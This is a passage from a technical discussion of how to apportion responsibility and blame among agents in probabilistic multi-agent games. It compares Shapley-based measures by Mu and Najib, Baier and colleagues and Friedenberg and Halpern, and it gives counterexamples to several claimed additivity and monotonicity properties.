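Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of blameworthiness, designed for a single agent, has the same problem as the but-for test. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, point out that this definition fails when the members of a group could easily have changed the outcome by coordinating. They therefore assign blameworthiness to groups first and then divide it among the members with the Shapley value, which they show is the only division with several properties they want.

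The factories could have saved the fish only if all three had acted together. If coordination costs them nothing and they know what solvent does, it is natural to give the group of three a value of 1 and every smaller group 0. Each factory then gets 1/3 again.

This seems to be the reverse of Mu and Najib's procedure. They consider what a coalition makes hard to avoid by keeping its strategies, and Friedenberg and Halpern consider what a group could have avoided by changing its conduct. But the Shapley value removes the difference, at least when a group's value is the reduction in probability that it could have achieved. Let $N$ be the set of all agents, and let

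$$g(C) = v(N) - v(N \setminus C)$$

be the most by which the agents in $C$ could have lowered the outcome's probability while all others kept their strategies. When agent $i$ joins $C$, this amount rises by

$$v(N \setminus C) - v\big(N \setminus (C \cup \{i\})\big).$$

In Mu and Najib's game, that is what agent $i$ adds if it joins after everyone outside $C$ has arrived. Each agent therefore contributes the same amount under any order of arrival in one game as under the reverse order in the other, so its average contribution is the same in both games.

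The assumption that everyone outside a coalition does their best to prevent the harm is therefore less odd than it first appears. It is equivalent to assuming that any group that might have acted differently would have done so as effectively as possible. One can still object that real groups coordinate badly, but this objection applies equally to any account that credits a group with everything it could have achieved.

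### The stone-throwers

Baier, Funke and Majumdar work with game trees, in which agents move one after another, possibly without seeing earlier moves, and a player called Nature makes the chance moves. They define three kinds of responsibility. For each kind, they identify certain minimal coalitions, assign 1 to every coalition that contains one of them and 0 to the rest, and then apply the Shapley value.

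A coalition is causally backward responsible for an outcome if it could have avoided the outcome by using a different strategy while all other agents and chance behaved as before, and no smaller part of the coalition could have done so. This is the but-for test applied to groups. After a vote of 7 to 4, any two of the seven winning voters could have reversed the result, so each of the seven should get 1/7. The extended version of the paper gives 1/4, which must be a slip, since seven shares of 1/4 would add up to 1.75. In the lake example, the only minimal coalition is all three factories, so each gets 1/3.

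The definition conflicts with Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of actual causation, the starting point for much of this literature. In one example, Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle. Suzy's stone arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Halpern and Pearl count Suzy's throw as a cause of the breaking, but not Billy's. They describe such a situation with equations, each of which determines one variable from earlier ones. To test whether Suzy's throw was a cause, they suppose that she had not thrown but keep fixed the fact that Billy's stone did not hit the bottle. The bottle then survives, so her throw was a cause.

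Baier and colleagues object to holding fixed the fact that Billy's stone did not hit the bottle, because nobody decided that. They vary only what agents choose. Neither thrower could have saved the bottle alone, but both together could have, so each gets responsibility 1/2. They support this with an example of two assassins who, unaware of each other, shoot the same person at the same moment. They argue that morality and law would hold both responsible even if one bullet arrives first.

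The example is persuasive but proves less than they suggest. People may condemn the two assassins equally simply because both meant to kill, and the model doesn't include intention. The law doesn't clearly support them either. Wright, as we saw, denies that a poisoner caused the victim's death if someone else beheaded the victim before the poison worked. The two sides disagree because they allow different facts to be held fixed. Halpern and Pearl's theory is better for determining whose stone broke the bottle, while Baier and colleagues' is better for determining whose choices could have saved it.

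Mu and Najib's degree of responsibility can match either answer, depending on the time limit. Suppose Suzy's stone takes one step to arrive and Billy's takes two. If the outcome is "the bottle breaks within two steps", each has degree 1/2. If it is "the bottle breaks in the next step", Suzy has degree 1 and Billy has degree 0, because his stone could not have arrived in time.

Baier and colleagues note that the story also doesn't specify whether Billy's throw depended on Suzy's. If he threw only because he saw her throw, she could have saved the bottle on her own by not throwing, but he could not. Her share of the responsibility then rises to 1 and his falls to 0.

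Baier and colleagues make a similar change to a case in which a bodyguard puts an antidote in his client's coffee and an assassin then adds poison, which the antidote neutralises. If the assassin would have added the poison anyway, the bodyguard alone is causally responsible for the client's survival. But suppose the assassin is an old friend who adds poison only when he sees the antidote go in, to make the bodyguard look important. Then neither man could have brought about the client's death by changing only his own strategy, but they could have done so together, so each gets a Shapley share of 1/2. According to Baier and colleagues, every version of Halpern and Pearl's theory still counts the antidote as a cause of survival. The theories differ on whether the assassin's readiness to respond is part of the situation, and it seems right to say that it is.

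### Chance and the demand for certainty

The lake, the vote and the stone-throwing are deterministic, and in such cases causal backward responsibility gives the same shares as Mu and Najib's degree. The two differ at the junction. If neither car brakes and they crash, Baier and colleagues' definition gives both cars 0, because it requires a coalition that could have ruled out the crash, and both cars might slide even if they brake. Baier and colleagues accept that nobody is responsible when nobody could have ensured a different outcome. That is hard to accept here, because the two cars raised the crash probability from 0.12 to 1 by not braking.

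The result also depends on when the modeller lets chance act. Suppose Nature decides, before the cars move and without their knowledge, whether each would stop if it braked. These decisions are then part of what happened, and the definition keeps them fixed:

| Which cars would have stopped | Probability | Car 1's share | Car 2's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only car 1 | 0.48 | 1 | 0 |
| Only car 2 | 0.08 | 0 | 1 |
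| Both | 0.32 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Neither | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |

On average car 1 gets $0.48 + 0.16 = 0.64$ and car 2 gets $0.08 + 0.16 = 0.24$, which are exactly Mu and Najib's degrees. At the junction, their degree is therefore the expected value of a but-for judgment by someone who knows the chance outcome. Baier and colleagues suggest a similar refinement, in which Nature moves first and one calculates responsibility separately for each of its choices. The degree and the expected judgment match here because braking is the best way to prevent a crash whatever the chance outcome. They differ when the best action depends on the hidden draw, because someone judging in hindsight finds that the agents could have prevented more than they could have planned to prevent.

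In the firing squad example, a marksman's degree of responsibility depends on whether chance is held fixed. Ten marksmen know that one of their rifles holds a live round, but not which one. All ten fire and the prisoner dies. If we hold fixed which rifle was live, the marksman who fired it has all the causal responsibility, a degree of 1. Mu and Najib's degree does not fix chance, so a coalition of $j$ marksmen has value $j/10$, and each marksman has degree 1/10. Chockler and Halpern treat this uncertainty separately with the degree of blame, which is an agent's expected degree of responsibility given its beliefs. It is also 1/10 for each marksman. Both figures can be correct because they measure different things: 1 is for what the marksman with the live round did, and 1/10 is for the risk each marksman took.

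### What the agents could know

Baier and colleagues' other two notions concern what agents could have ensured. A coalition is forward responsible for an outcome if it could avoid that outcome whatever the others did, and no smaller part of the coalition could. This depends only on the game, not on how anyone played. Baier and colleagues explain in their survey that forward notions are useful when engineers are designing a system, and backward notions when they are investigating a failure.

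A coalition is strategically backward responsible if, at some point in the actual run, it could have guaranteed avoiding the outcome using only what its members knew. Suppose A and B store their waste, and C, having seen this, releases solvent. C could have ensured that the fish survived, so its strategic share is 1, while its forward share is still 1/3.

The result is stranger when the factories act without seeing each other. Suppose that only A releases solvent. A could not have guaranteed the fish's survival, because for all it knew B or C might have killed them. Only the three together could, so each gets 1/3, including the two that did nothing wrong. Likewise, in Baier and colleagues' own example of a secret ballot, all $n$ voters are strategically responsible for a candidate's defeat to degree $1/n$, even those who voted for her. In the factory case, causal backward responsibility and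 Mu and Najib's degree both assign all responsibility to A, because they take the other agents' actual strategies as given, whether or not A could have known them.

A strategic share therefore measures what agents had the power to ensure better than it measures what they contributed. This is roughly the intended meaning, since the paper links strategic responsibility to capacity and causal responsibility to causation. It also proves that, if agents remember their own moves, a coalition is forward responsible exactly when it contains, for each run with the bad outcome, a coalition that is strategically responsible for that run, and no smaller part of it does.

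*Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information* (Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues, 2019) proposes another treatment of limited knowledge and also divides responsibility with a Shapley-based method. Baier and colleagues criticise its underlying backward notion of responsibility because it only requires that a coalition had a strategy for avoiding the outcome from the game's actual state. That strategy might have failed in other states that the coalition's members could not tell apart from the actual one. An agent can therefore be responsible in one run and not in another, even though it knew and did the same things in both.

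They also object that the notion treats similar agents differently. In the example of two cars meeting in a lane, each car must pick a side without seeing the other's choice. Written as a tree, the game has car 1 choose first and car 2 second. When car 2 chooses, car 1 is already on the north side, so car 2 could avoid a crash by going south and is therefore responsible. When car 1 chooses, neither side is sure to avoid a crash, so car 1 is not responsible. This criticism seems weaker, because the asymmetry comes from writing simultaneous moves as a sequence. Yazdanpanah and colleagues use concurrent games, in which both cars would move in a single step. The objection about indistinguishable states still stands, because it does not depend on the order of moves.

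### Active and passive responsibility, and the change from 2025 to 2026

Mu and Najib's definition replaces one they published a year earlier with Nir Oren in *Responsibility-aware Strategic Reasoning in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2025). The earlier definition built on the distinction between active and passive responsibility in Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023). An agent is actively responsible for an outcome if the others could not have avoided it once this agent had acted as it did, though all the agents together could have. An agent is passively responsible if it could have avoided the outcome by itself, given what the others did.

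In the lake example, every factory is actively responsible and none is passively responsible. If the fish die only when all three factories release solvent, every factory is passively responsible and none is actively responsible. When agents join a coalition one at a time, an actively responsible agent completes the guarantee if it joins first, and a passively responsible agent does so if it joins last. If any two releases are enough to kill the fish and all three factories release, a factory makes the difference only when it joins second, so none is responsible in either sense. Mu and Najib's 2026 definition gives each factory 1/3 because it also includes the coalitions in between.

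To measure degrees, Mu and colleagues used ratios of probabilities. Given a joint plan, they defined

$$\text{active degree of } i = \frac{P(i \text{ follows the plan and the outcome occurs})}{P(\text{the outcome occurs})},$$

$$\text{passive degree of } i = \frac{P(\text{the others follow the plan and the outcome does not occur})}{P(\text{the outcome does not occur})}.$$

The active degree is 0 if the outcome is unavoidable, and the passive degree is 0 if the agents could not have brought it about. Take the plan in which neither car brakes, and suppose each car in fact brakes half the time. The crash probability is 0.48, and the degrees are as follows.

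| | Active degree (2025) | Passive degree (2025) | Degree of responsibility (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | 0.40 / 0.48 ≈ 0.83 | 0.20 / 0.52 ≈ 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Car 2 | 0.30 / 0.48 ≈ 0.63 | 0.10 / 0.52 ≈ 0.19 | 0.08 |

All three columns rank car 1 above car 2, but the two ratios, the active and passive degrees, have serious faults. The active degree is the probability, given a crash, that the car had carried on. It can be high for an agent that made no difference. For example, if car 2 has no working brakes, its active degree is still 0.5, although its 2026 degree is 0. The passive degree is undefined when neither car ever brakes, because its numerator and denominator are both 0. Neither the active degrees nor the passive degrees add up to a meaningful total.

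(The ratios are also easy to get wrong. In one of their examples two agents collide if both try to catch a ball, and each skips the catch with probability $x$. The passive degree should be $(1-x)/(2-x)$. Mu and colleagues print $x(1-x)/(1-x+x^2)$, because they count the collision itself among the ways to avoid one.)

Mu and Najib say that the earlier approach did not use counterfactual reasoning or guarantee a fair division. This is true of the active ratio but less so of passive responsibility, which is defined by what an agent could have done instead. The new version replaces the ratios with differences between lowest achievable probabilities and merges the two degrees into one, whose sum over all agents is the attributable value. However, it gives 1/3 both to a factory whose release was redundant and to one whose release was indispensable, while the older pair of notions distinguished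 these cases. Anyone who needs that distinction can report an agent's first and last marginal contributions next to its degree. For car 1, when neither car brakes, these are 0.48 and 0.80.

### Optimism and pessimism about what nobody observed

A strategy covers even states the game never reaches, but an accident investigator often has only a record of what happened. Research on transition systems, which model states and the possible moves between them without probabilities, starts from such a record. Each agent in these systems is a single state or a group of states, and it decides where the system goes next from there.

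This approach assesses a coalition by letting its members choose freely while all other agents repeat their recorded moves. However, a coalition's new choice may lead to a state that the record does not cover. In the optimistic version, whoever controls that state helps to avoid the failure. In the pessimistic version, they try to bring it about unless they belong to the coalition. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Using General Power Indices* (Baier, van den Bossche and colleagues, 2024) studies both versions.

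In a smaller version of a railway example from *Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems* (Baier, Klüppelholz and Lehmann, 2024), Alice controls a switch that sends a train either straight to a blocked platform or to a second switch. Bob controls the second switch, which leads to the blocked platform or a free one. Alice sends the train straight to the blocked platform, so Bob never acts. On the optimistic assumption, Alice could have relied on Bob to choose the free platform, so she gets a share of 1 and Bob gets 0. On the pessimistic assumption, Bob would have sent the train to the blocked platform unless he was in the coalition. Only the two together could have prevented the failure, so each gets 1/2.

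The pessimistic version gives Bob half the responsibility for a switch he never touched, which seems unfair. But Baier, Klüppelholz and Lehmann report that the optimistic version gives every agent either 0 or the same constant, so it only separates responsible agents from the rest. They prefer the pessimistic version partly because it can make finer distinctions.

Mu and Najib need neither optimism nor pessimism about Bob, because the strategy profile already includes what he would have done. If his strategy was to choose the free platform, Alice's degree is 1 and his is 0. If it was to choose the blocked one, each has degree 1/2. Their assumption that outsiders prevent the harm differs from optimism about Bob, because their calculation varies the outsiders' conduct, while the transition systems vary the coalition's conduct and keep the outsiders' conduct as it was. Optimism and pessimism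 are ways to guess a missing strategy. An investigator does not need to guess when a controller's program is on file, but may have only the record when the signaller is human.

Mu and Najib also mention the opposite assumption for outcomes that agents want, under which outsiders try to bring the outcome about. This would change the sign of the results, because for every coalition the highest achievable probability that the fish survive is 1 minus the lowest achievable probability that they die. When all three factories release solvent, each would have a degree of $-1/3$ for the fish's survival instead of $1/3$ for their death. A negative degree here means that the agent made a good outcome harder to achieve, so the reversed version gives the same information as the original applied to the harm.

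## Which fairness and consistency properties hold

Mu and Najib defend their measure by claiming that it has six properties. Three concern fairness between agents for a single outcome, and three concern consistency between one agent's degrees of responsibility for different outcomes.

| Property | Claim |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | The agents' degrees add up to the attributable value. |
| Symmetry | Two agents have equal degrees if they add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them. |
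| Null player | An agent that adds nothing to any coalition has degree 0. |
| Sub-additivity | An agent's degree for "$\varphi_1$ or $\varphi_2$" is at most the sum of its degrees for $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$. |
| Exact additivity | The degree equals that sum if the two outcomes can never both happen and "$\varphi_1$ or $\varphi_2$" is avoidable. |
| Monotonicity | If $\varphi_1$ implies $\varphi_2$ and $\varphi_2$ is avoidable, an agent's degree for $\varphi_1$ is at most its degree for $\varphi_2$. |

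The three fairness properties hold. The three consistency properties do not hold as the May 2026 paper states them, but weaker versions do. Here, an outcome is avoidable if some strategy profile gives it a probability below 1.

### Efficiency, symmetry and the null player

All three fairness properties follow from picturing the agents joining one at a time. Efficiency holds because the marginal contributions in any order of arrival add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, the attributable value. The value of each coalition in between is added when an agent's arrival forms it and subtracted when the next agent joins, so it cancels. Since the total is the same for every order, the agents' averages over all orders also add up to it.

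For blame, efficiency means that the agents' shares add up to the whole avoidable risk, so none of it goes unassigned. It also means that shares shrink as the group grows. If a hundred factories each release enough solvent to kill all the fish in a lake, each has a degree of 1/100, although any one of them acting alone would have had a degree of 1. Anyone who thinks that a second culprit should not reduce the blame on the first has to reject efficiency.

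Mu and Najib's proof of this property is wrong, although the result is standard. They give each coalition $J$ the weight $|J|!\,(n-|J|-1)!/n!$ and claim that the weights of all coalitions sum to 1. With two agents, the empty coalition and the two single-agent coalitions each have weight 1/2, so the sum is 1.5. With $n$ agents it is $1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1n$. The weights sum to 1 only if we fix one agent and count just the coalitions that do not contain it. They also claim that, for a given coalition, the amounts that each outside agent would add sum to the attributable value. At the junction, when neither car brakes, the cars would add 0.48 and 0.08 to the empty coalition, a total of 0.56, but the attributable value is 0.88.

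Symmetry holds, meaning that agents $i$ and $j$ receive equal responsibility if they add the same amount to every coalition containing neither. To prove this, we can pair each order of arrival with the one in which $i$ and $j$ swap places. Agent $i$ adds as much in one as agent $j$ adds in the other, so their averages over all orders are equal. Mu and Najib prove symmetry this way, and their proof is correct.

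Symmetry does not guarantee that agents that behave the same way have equal degrees, as the case where neither car brakes showed. Agents that behave very differently can also be symmetric. If car 1 has good brakes and uses them five times in six, while car 2 has bad brakes and never uses them, each car alone has a coalition value of 0.2. Each then has a degree of about 0.107, so car 1's occasional failure to brake counts as much as car 2's constant failure.

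The null-player property holds because an agent's degree is an average of its marginal contributions, so an agent whose contributions are all zero has degree zero. No agent gets a positive degree merely for belonging to a group that caused harm, and adding irrelevant agents to the model leaves everyone else's degree unchanged.

### Outcomes joined by "or"

Shapley's additivity axiom is about adding two games with the same players. Mu and Najib consider applying it to two separate concurrent stochastic games but find the result uninteresting. They instead ask, as an investigator might, how an agent's degree of responsibility for "a crash or a delay" relates to its degrees for a crash and for a delay.

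The degrees of responsibility for two outcomes do not always add up to the degree for "one or the other". If both cars brake, their degrees for a crash are both 0, and their degrees for safe passage are 0.64 and 0.24. But "a crash or safe passage" is certain whatever anyone does, so nobody has any responsibility for it. Sub-additivity allows for such cases because it makes the sum only an upper limit, while exact additivity excludes them by requiring the combined outcome to be avoidable.

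Small invented examples refute both claims. With a single agent, the degree of responsibility is the outcome's probability under the agent's strategy minus the lowest probability the agent could have achieved. Suppose a dispatcher has two parcels to send and two vans. One van will break down, each is equally likely to do so, and the dispatcher cannot tell which.

| | Parcel 1 late | Parcel 2 late | At least one late |
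|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels in different vans | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Parcels in the same van | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The dispatcher uses different vans. Her degree for each parcel's lateness is 0, because she could not have made that parcel less likely to be late. Her degree for "at least one parcel is late" is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, but sub-additivity would limit it to 0.

Exact additivity fails. Suppose a doctor can prescribe drug A, which always causes a rash, or drug B, which causes nausea with probability 0.9 and otherwise has no side effect. No patient gets both symptoms, and "a rash or nausea" is avoidable because drug B sometimes causes neither. If the doctor prescribes drug A, his degree of responsibility is 1 for the rash and 0 for nausea. Additivity would make his degree for "a rash or nausea" 1, but it is $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$.

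The doctor's case also violates monotonicity, because a rash implies "a rash or nausea" but his degree falls from 1 to 0.1. It falls because the wider outcome was hard to avoid, but with several agents, monotonicity can fail even if that outcome was easy to avoid. Suppose factory A stands on a lake and factory B on a river, and each releases solvent that kills the fish in its own water. Either could have stored its waste. For the outcome "the fish in the lake die", A has a degree of 1 and B has 0. For "the fish in the lake or the river die", each release is enough by itself, as with the factories that shared a lake, and A's degree drops to 1/2.

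One small change to the junction makes all three claims false. Suppose a crash is severe if neither car tried to brake, and light if at least one car braked and slid.

| | Severe crash | Light crash | Any crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither brakes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only car 1 brakes | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Only car 2 brakes | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Both brake | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

If neither car brakes, either could have ruled out a severe crash by braking, so each has a degree of 1/2 for it. Both have a degree of 0 for a light crash, which could not happen under their strategies. For a crash of any kind, the degrees are 0.64 and 0.24 as before. Car 1's 0.64 is more than $0.5 + 0$, which contradicts sub-additivity. Car 2's 0.24 is less than its 0.5 for a severe crash alone, which contradicts monotonicity. Exact additivity fails for both cars.

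These results count against the claims more than against the measure. It seems right that the dispatcher is responsible for making some delay certain but not for either parcel's delay, and that the doctor could hardly have spared his patient every side effect. But the results create a practical problem, because Factory A would prefer an investigator to ask who polluted the region's waters, while its victims would prefer to ask who polluted the lake. An investigator therefore has to choose a description of the outcome before calculating, and cannot add up an agent's degrees of responsibility for separate harms to get its degree for the whole.

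Mu and Najib conjecture that their properties would also hold if outsiders tried to bring the outcome about, the version they suggest for outcomes that agents want. The fairness properties would hold, because the arguments from orders of arrival work for any coalition values, but the consistency properties would not. In this version, a single agent's degree is the outcome's probability minus the highest probability it could have had. Under drug A, the doctor's degrees would be 0 for a rash, $-0.9$ for nausea and 0 for "a rash or nausea", which is more than the sum of the other two. Under drug B, his degree would be 0 for nausea but $-0.1$ for "a rash or nausea", so monotonicity would fail as well.

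### The errors in the proofs

The proof of sub-additivity starts from a true statement. Whatever strategies the agents use, the probability of "$\varphi_1$ or $\varphi_2$" is at most the sum of the two separate probabilities. The outsiders then minimise both sides, and Mu and Najib rely on the inequality

$$\min_x\,[f(x) + g(x)] \le \min_x f(x) + \min_x g(x).$$

The inequality is the wrong way round. The left-hand side uses the same $x$ for both terms, whereas the right-hand side allows a different choice for each. The doctor can reduce the probability of a rash to 0 with drug B or the probability of nausea to 0 with drug A, but not both, and the lowest possible sum is 0.9.

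Correcting the inequality would not fix the proof, because Mu and Najib also assume, here and in their other two consistency proofs, that larger coalition values give a larger Shapley value. But an agent's Shapley value depends on the differences between coalition values with and without the agent, so raising the value of a coalition without the agent lowers the agent's Shapley value.

The bakery from the introduction to the Shapley value illustrates this. A owns the oven and gets 115 of the 180 that all three earn, because B and C can earn nothing without it. Suppose B and C find a way to earn 60 together by selling cold sandwiches, and every other coalition earns the same as before. A now adds 120 instead of 180 when it arrives last, which happens in a third of the orders, so its share falls by 20 to 95 even though no coalition's value has fallen.

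The two errors are independent. In the dispatcher's case, the coalition values satisfy the inequality Mu and Najib wanted. With the dispatcher's strategy fixed, the value for "at least one late" is 1, and the values for the two parcels sum to 1. With nobody's strategy fixed, they are 0.5 and 1. The degrees are still not sub-additive. In the doctor's case, the inequality fails, since 0.9 exceeds $0 + 0$, but his degrees are sub-additive.

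The proofs of exact additivity and monotonicity also rely on the inference that an agent must have a positive degree of responsibility for any avoidable outcome. But if both cars brake, a crash has a probability of 0.12 and is avoidable, yet both cars have degree 0.

Mu and Najib's worked examples could not have exposed these problems. For monotonicity, they compare a crash in the next step with a crash within two steps. At the junction these have the same probability, so the degrees must be equal. For sub-additivity, they use "a crash or safe passage" and give it a probability of 0.12 when both cars brake, but the correct figure is 1. The error doesn't affect the degrees, which are 0 because every coalition has the same value, but it contradicts their next example, where they treat the combined outcome as unavoidable.

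### Weaker versions that are true

Additivity does hold if the two outcomes can never both happen and, for every coalition, a single strategy of the outsiders minimises both probabilities. Call this strategy $\tau^*$, and write $P_1$ and $P_2$ for the probabilities of the two outcomes while the coalition $J$ keeps its strategies. Then

$$v_{1 \text{ or } 2}(J) = \min_{\tau}\,[P_1(\tau) + P_2(\tau)] = P_1(\tau^*) + P_2(\tau^*) = v_1(J) + v_2(J).$$

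The coalition values add, so the degrees add too. Suppose a quarter of all crashes at the junction are severe, whatever the cars did. Braking then makes both severe and light crashes less likely. If neither car brakes, car 1's degrees are 0.16 for a severe crash and 0.48 for a light one, and car 2's are 0.06 and 0.18. These add up to the earlier degrees of 0.64 and 0.24 for a crash of either kind. In the earlier variant, the condition failed because braking turned severe crashes into light ones.

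Without the condition on outsiders, the total is still sub-additive for outcomes that can never both happen, meaning that the attributable value of "$\varphi_1$ or $\varphi_2$" is at most the sum of their separate attributable values. This is because the probabilities under the actual profile add exactly, while the lowest achievable probability of the combined outcome is at least the sum of the separate minima. In the variant with severe and light crashes, the attributable value is 1 for a severe crash, 0 for a light crash, and 0.88 for any crash. The value for any crash is 0.12 below the sum because every driving policy leaves at least a 0.12 probability of some crash. Individual agents can still exceed the limit, as car 1 did.

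*Monotonic solutions of cooperative games* (Young, 1985) gives the true counterpart of the monotonicity claim. If a game changes so that a player's contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same, that player's share must not fall. The Shapley value has this property because it averages those contributions with fixed positive weights. Widening an outcome therefore cannot lower an agent's degree of responsibility as long as it lowers none of the agent's marginal contributions. Factory A's case does not meet this condition, because A's contribution after B has joined falls from 1 to 0 when the outcome widens from the lake to either body of water.

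Mu and Najib informally describe consistency as the requirement that an agent's share does not decrease when its influence increases. This is close to Young's principle, which their measure satisfies, but their formal claim is different. To illustrate the principle, suppose car 1's brakes in the junction example become perfectly reliable and, as before, neither car brakes. Car 1 now misses a better opportunity by not braking, so its marginal contributions rise from 0.48 and 0.80 to 0.6 and 1, and its degree rises from 0.64 to 0.8. Car 2's first contribution falls from 0.08 to 0, its other one stays at 0.4, and its degree falls from 0.24 to 0.2.

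Young's principle compares an agent's contributions rather than its conduct, and the two do not always change together. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) shows that the Shapley value can violate a different requirement, that an agent should not receive more blame for behaving better.

### Whether the Shapley value is still the only possible rule

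Shapley's uniqueness theorem is the main argument for choosing the Shapley value over other rules that also look fair. In the last of the earlier lake examples, C's release alone was enough to kill the fish, while A's and B's were enough only together. The Shapley value gave C 2/3, a rescaled Banzhaf index gave it 3/5, and it was not intuitively clear which was fairer. If the theorem depends on additivity and outcomes do not add, this argument might seem to fail.

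Additivity for outcomes fails because the coalition values for "$\varphi_1$ or $\varphi_2$" differ from the sum of the coalition values for $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ separately. This doesn't violate the Shapley value's additivity axiom, which only requires Shapley values to add when coalition values do. It remains open whether adding coalition values means anything in a theory of responsibility. If it doesn't, the axiom is a poor reason to prefer one division of blame to another.

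Combining two separate games, the operation that Mu and Najib set aside, gives this property a meaning. Suppose the road is snowy on half of all days and dry on the other half, the drivers can see which, and braking always works on a dry road. If neither car ever brakes, the degrees are 0.64 for car 1 and 0.24 for car 2 on a snowy day, and 0.5 each on a dry one. Before anyone knows the weather, each coalition's value is the average of its values on the two kinds of day, because outsiders can respond to the weather they see. The degrees are therefore averages too, 0.57 for car 1 and 0.37 for car 2. It is reasonable to require of any rule that responsibility assessed before a visible chance event equal the average of the responsibilities assessed after it.

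This requirement is enough for Shapley's proof. The first step is to subtract the empty coalition's value from all the others, which changes no marginal contribution, as *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) points out. If neither car brakes in the snow, the values become 0.48 for car 1, 0.08 for car 2 and 0.88 for both. We can split these into three elementary games:

- one worth 0.48, in which only car 1's conduct matters;
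- one worth 0.08, in which only car 2's conduct matters;
- one worth 0.32, in which there is a crash only if both cars carry on.

Efficiency, symmetry and the null-player axiom determine how to divide each of these. Car 1 gets all of the 0.48, car 2 gets all of the 0.08, and they share the 0.32 equally. Additivity then gives the usual 0.64 and 0.24. The three amounts are also the probabilities that only car 1, only car 2 or both would have stopped, so at the junction each part of Shapley's decomposition corresponds to a possible state of the brakes. In other games, some elementary games have negative weights, which cannot be probabilities, but the algebra still works if one moves those games to the other side of the equation.

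*Shapley Revisited* (2025) addresses a similar question for databases, examining what the axioms mean for Shapley-based measures of how responsible each piece of data is for a query's answer. It also notes that Shapley's 1953 paper used different axioms from the modern ones, so the original theorem does not justify the modern list. It states a separate uniqueness theorem for that list.

Whether the axioms single out one rule also depends on the class of games. The axioms compare one game with another, so they become weaker when there are fewer games to compare, and a rule that is unique among all games may not be unique within a smaller class. Pintér (2008), in *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value*, notes that Shapley's axioms single out his rule among monotone games, in which adding a player never lowers a coalition's value, but not among strictly monotone games, in which adding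 a player always raises it. This is because strictly monotone games have no null players, so the null-player axiom has no effect, and dividing the total equally satisfies the other three.

Coalition values never fall when an agent joins, and every monotone list of coalition values between 0 and 1 arises from some concurrent stochastic game. In one such game, each agent has a harmful and a harmless action, and the probability of the outcome is the value listed for the set of agents who choose the harmful one. Suppose every agent chooses the harmful action. To prevent the outcome, agents outside a coalition would do best to switch to the harmless action, so each coalition's value is the one listed for it. If the rule must divide expected damage in money as well as probability, values can also exceed 1.

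Young's theorem characterizes the Shapley value without assuming additivity. *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity* (Young 1982), the working paper behind the 1985 article, proves that the Shapley value is the only efficient and symmetric rule that satisfies Young's monotonicity principle. These conditions imply the null-player property. Young also observes that the proof uses only one consequence of monotonicity, that a player's share depends only on that player's own marginal contributions.

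This is enough to settle the dispute over C's 2/3. If the fish in the lake are worth 1 million, C adds 1 million to every coalition except {A, B}, to which it adds nothing. A bigger lake might hold fish worth 2 million, with any single release killing half of them and any two killing them all. There too, C adds 1 million if it joins first or second and nothing if it joins third. The three factories are interchangeable in the bigger lake, so by efficiency and symmetry each must bear a third of the 2 million, or 2/3 of a million. Because C contributes the same in both lakes, it must also bear 2/3 of a million in the original one. A and B are interchangeable there, so each bears 1/6 of a million. The rescaled Banzhaf index gives C different amounts in the two lakes, even though its contributions are the same.

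Young's working paper covers only superadditive games, in which two disjoint coalitions are together worth at least the sum of their separate values. Overdetermined harms violate this condition. If one factory's release is enough to kill all the fish, two factories each have a value of 1 alone and a value of 1 together. Pintér covers such games by proving that Young's axioms uniquely determine the Shapley value on monotone games, and also on strictly monotone games.

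This is a better foundation for responsibility than additivity. Friedenberg and Halpern already rely on it, deriving their division of group blame from efficiency, symmetry and Young's monotonicity. Their coalition values and those of Mu and Najib are what Pintér calls duals, and both lead to the same shares. *On Blame Attribution* proves the corresponding uniqueness result for agents who make a sequence of decisions.

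One can accept either theorem and still reject its axioms. *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023) discusses a family of rules that mix the Shapley value with equal division. They satisfy efficiency, symmetry and a weaker monotonicity condition, under which an agent's share must not fall unless the total or one of its contributions falls. Suppose such a rule divides a tenth of the attributable value equally and the rest by the Shapley value. If only car 2 brakes, car 2 then bears 0.024 of the 0.48 even though it did everything it could. Within this family, only the Shapley value also satisfies the null-player axiom. An organisation that wants each member of a team to answer for part of the team's failures, whatever that member did, would have to give up this axiom.

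## Computing responsibility: algorithms, complexity and software

Engineers use model checking software to check claims such as "this system fails with probability at most 0.001" against a model. The claims must be written in a formal language. Mu and Najib want to check claims about responsibility in the same way, so they extend probabilistic alternating-time temporal logic to a language called PATL-SR.

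### Three formulas for the junction

A PATL-SR formula can set a bound on a probability, an expected reward or a degree of responsibility. The circle in these examples means "in the next step". The first formula bounds a probability:

$$\langle\{1\}\rangle\,\mathbf{P}_{\le 0.2}[\bigcirc\,\mathit{crash}]$$

In words, car 1 has a strategy that keeps the probability of a crash in the next step at or below 0.2, whatever car 2 does. This is true because car 1 can brake. The same formula for car 2 is false because the lowest crash probability car 2 can guarantee is 0.6.

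The second formula bounds car 1's reward:

$$\langle\{1,2\}\rangle\,\mathbf{R}_{\ge 1}[\bigcirc(\mathit{crash}\lor\mathit{pass})]$$

It means that the two cars together have a strategy that gives car 1 an expected reward of at least 1 by the time they have crashed or passed. This is true with the rewards invented earlier (10 for carrying on, $-15$ for a crash), because if car 1 carries on and car 2 brakes, the expected reward is $10 - 15 \times 0.6 = 1$. A formula for car 1 alone would be unclear, because Mu and Najib do not specify how agents outside the coalition behave in reward formulas.

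The third formula bounds a degree of responsibility:

$$\langle\{1,2\}\rangle\,\mathbf{D}_{\le 0.3}[\mathsf{bCR}_2(\vec\sigma,\bigcirc\,\mathit{crash})]$$

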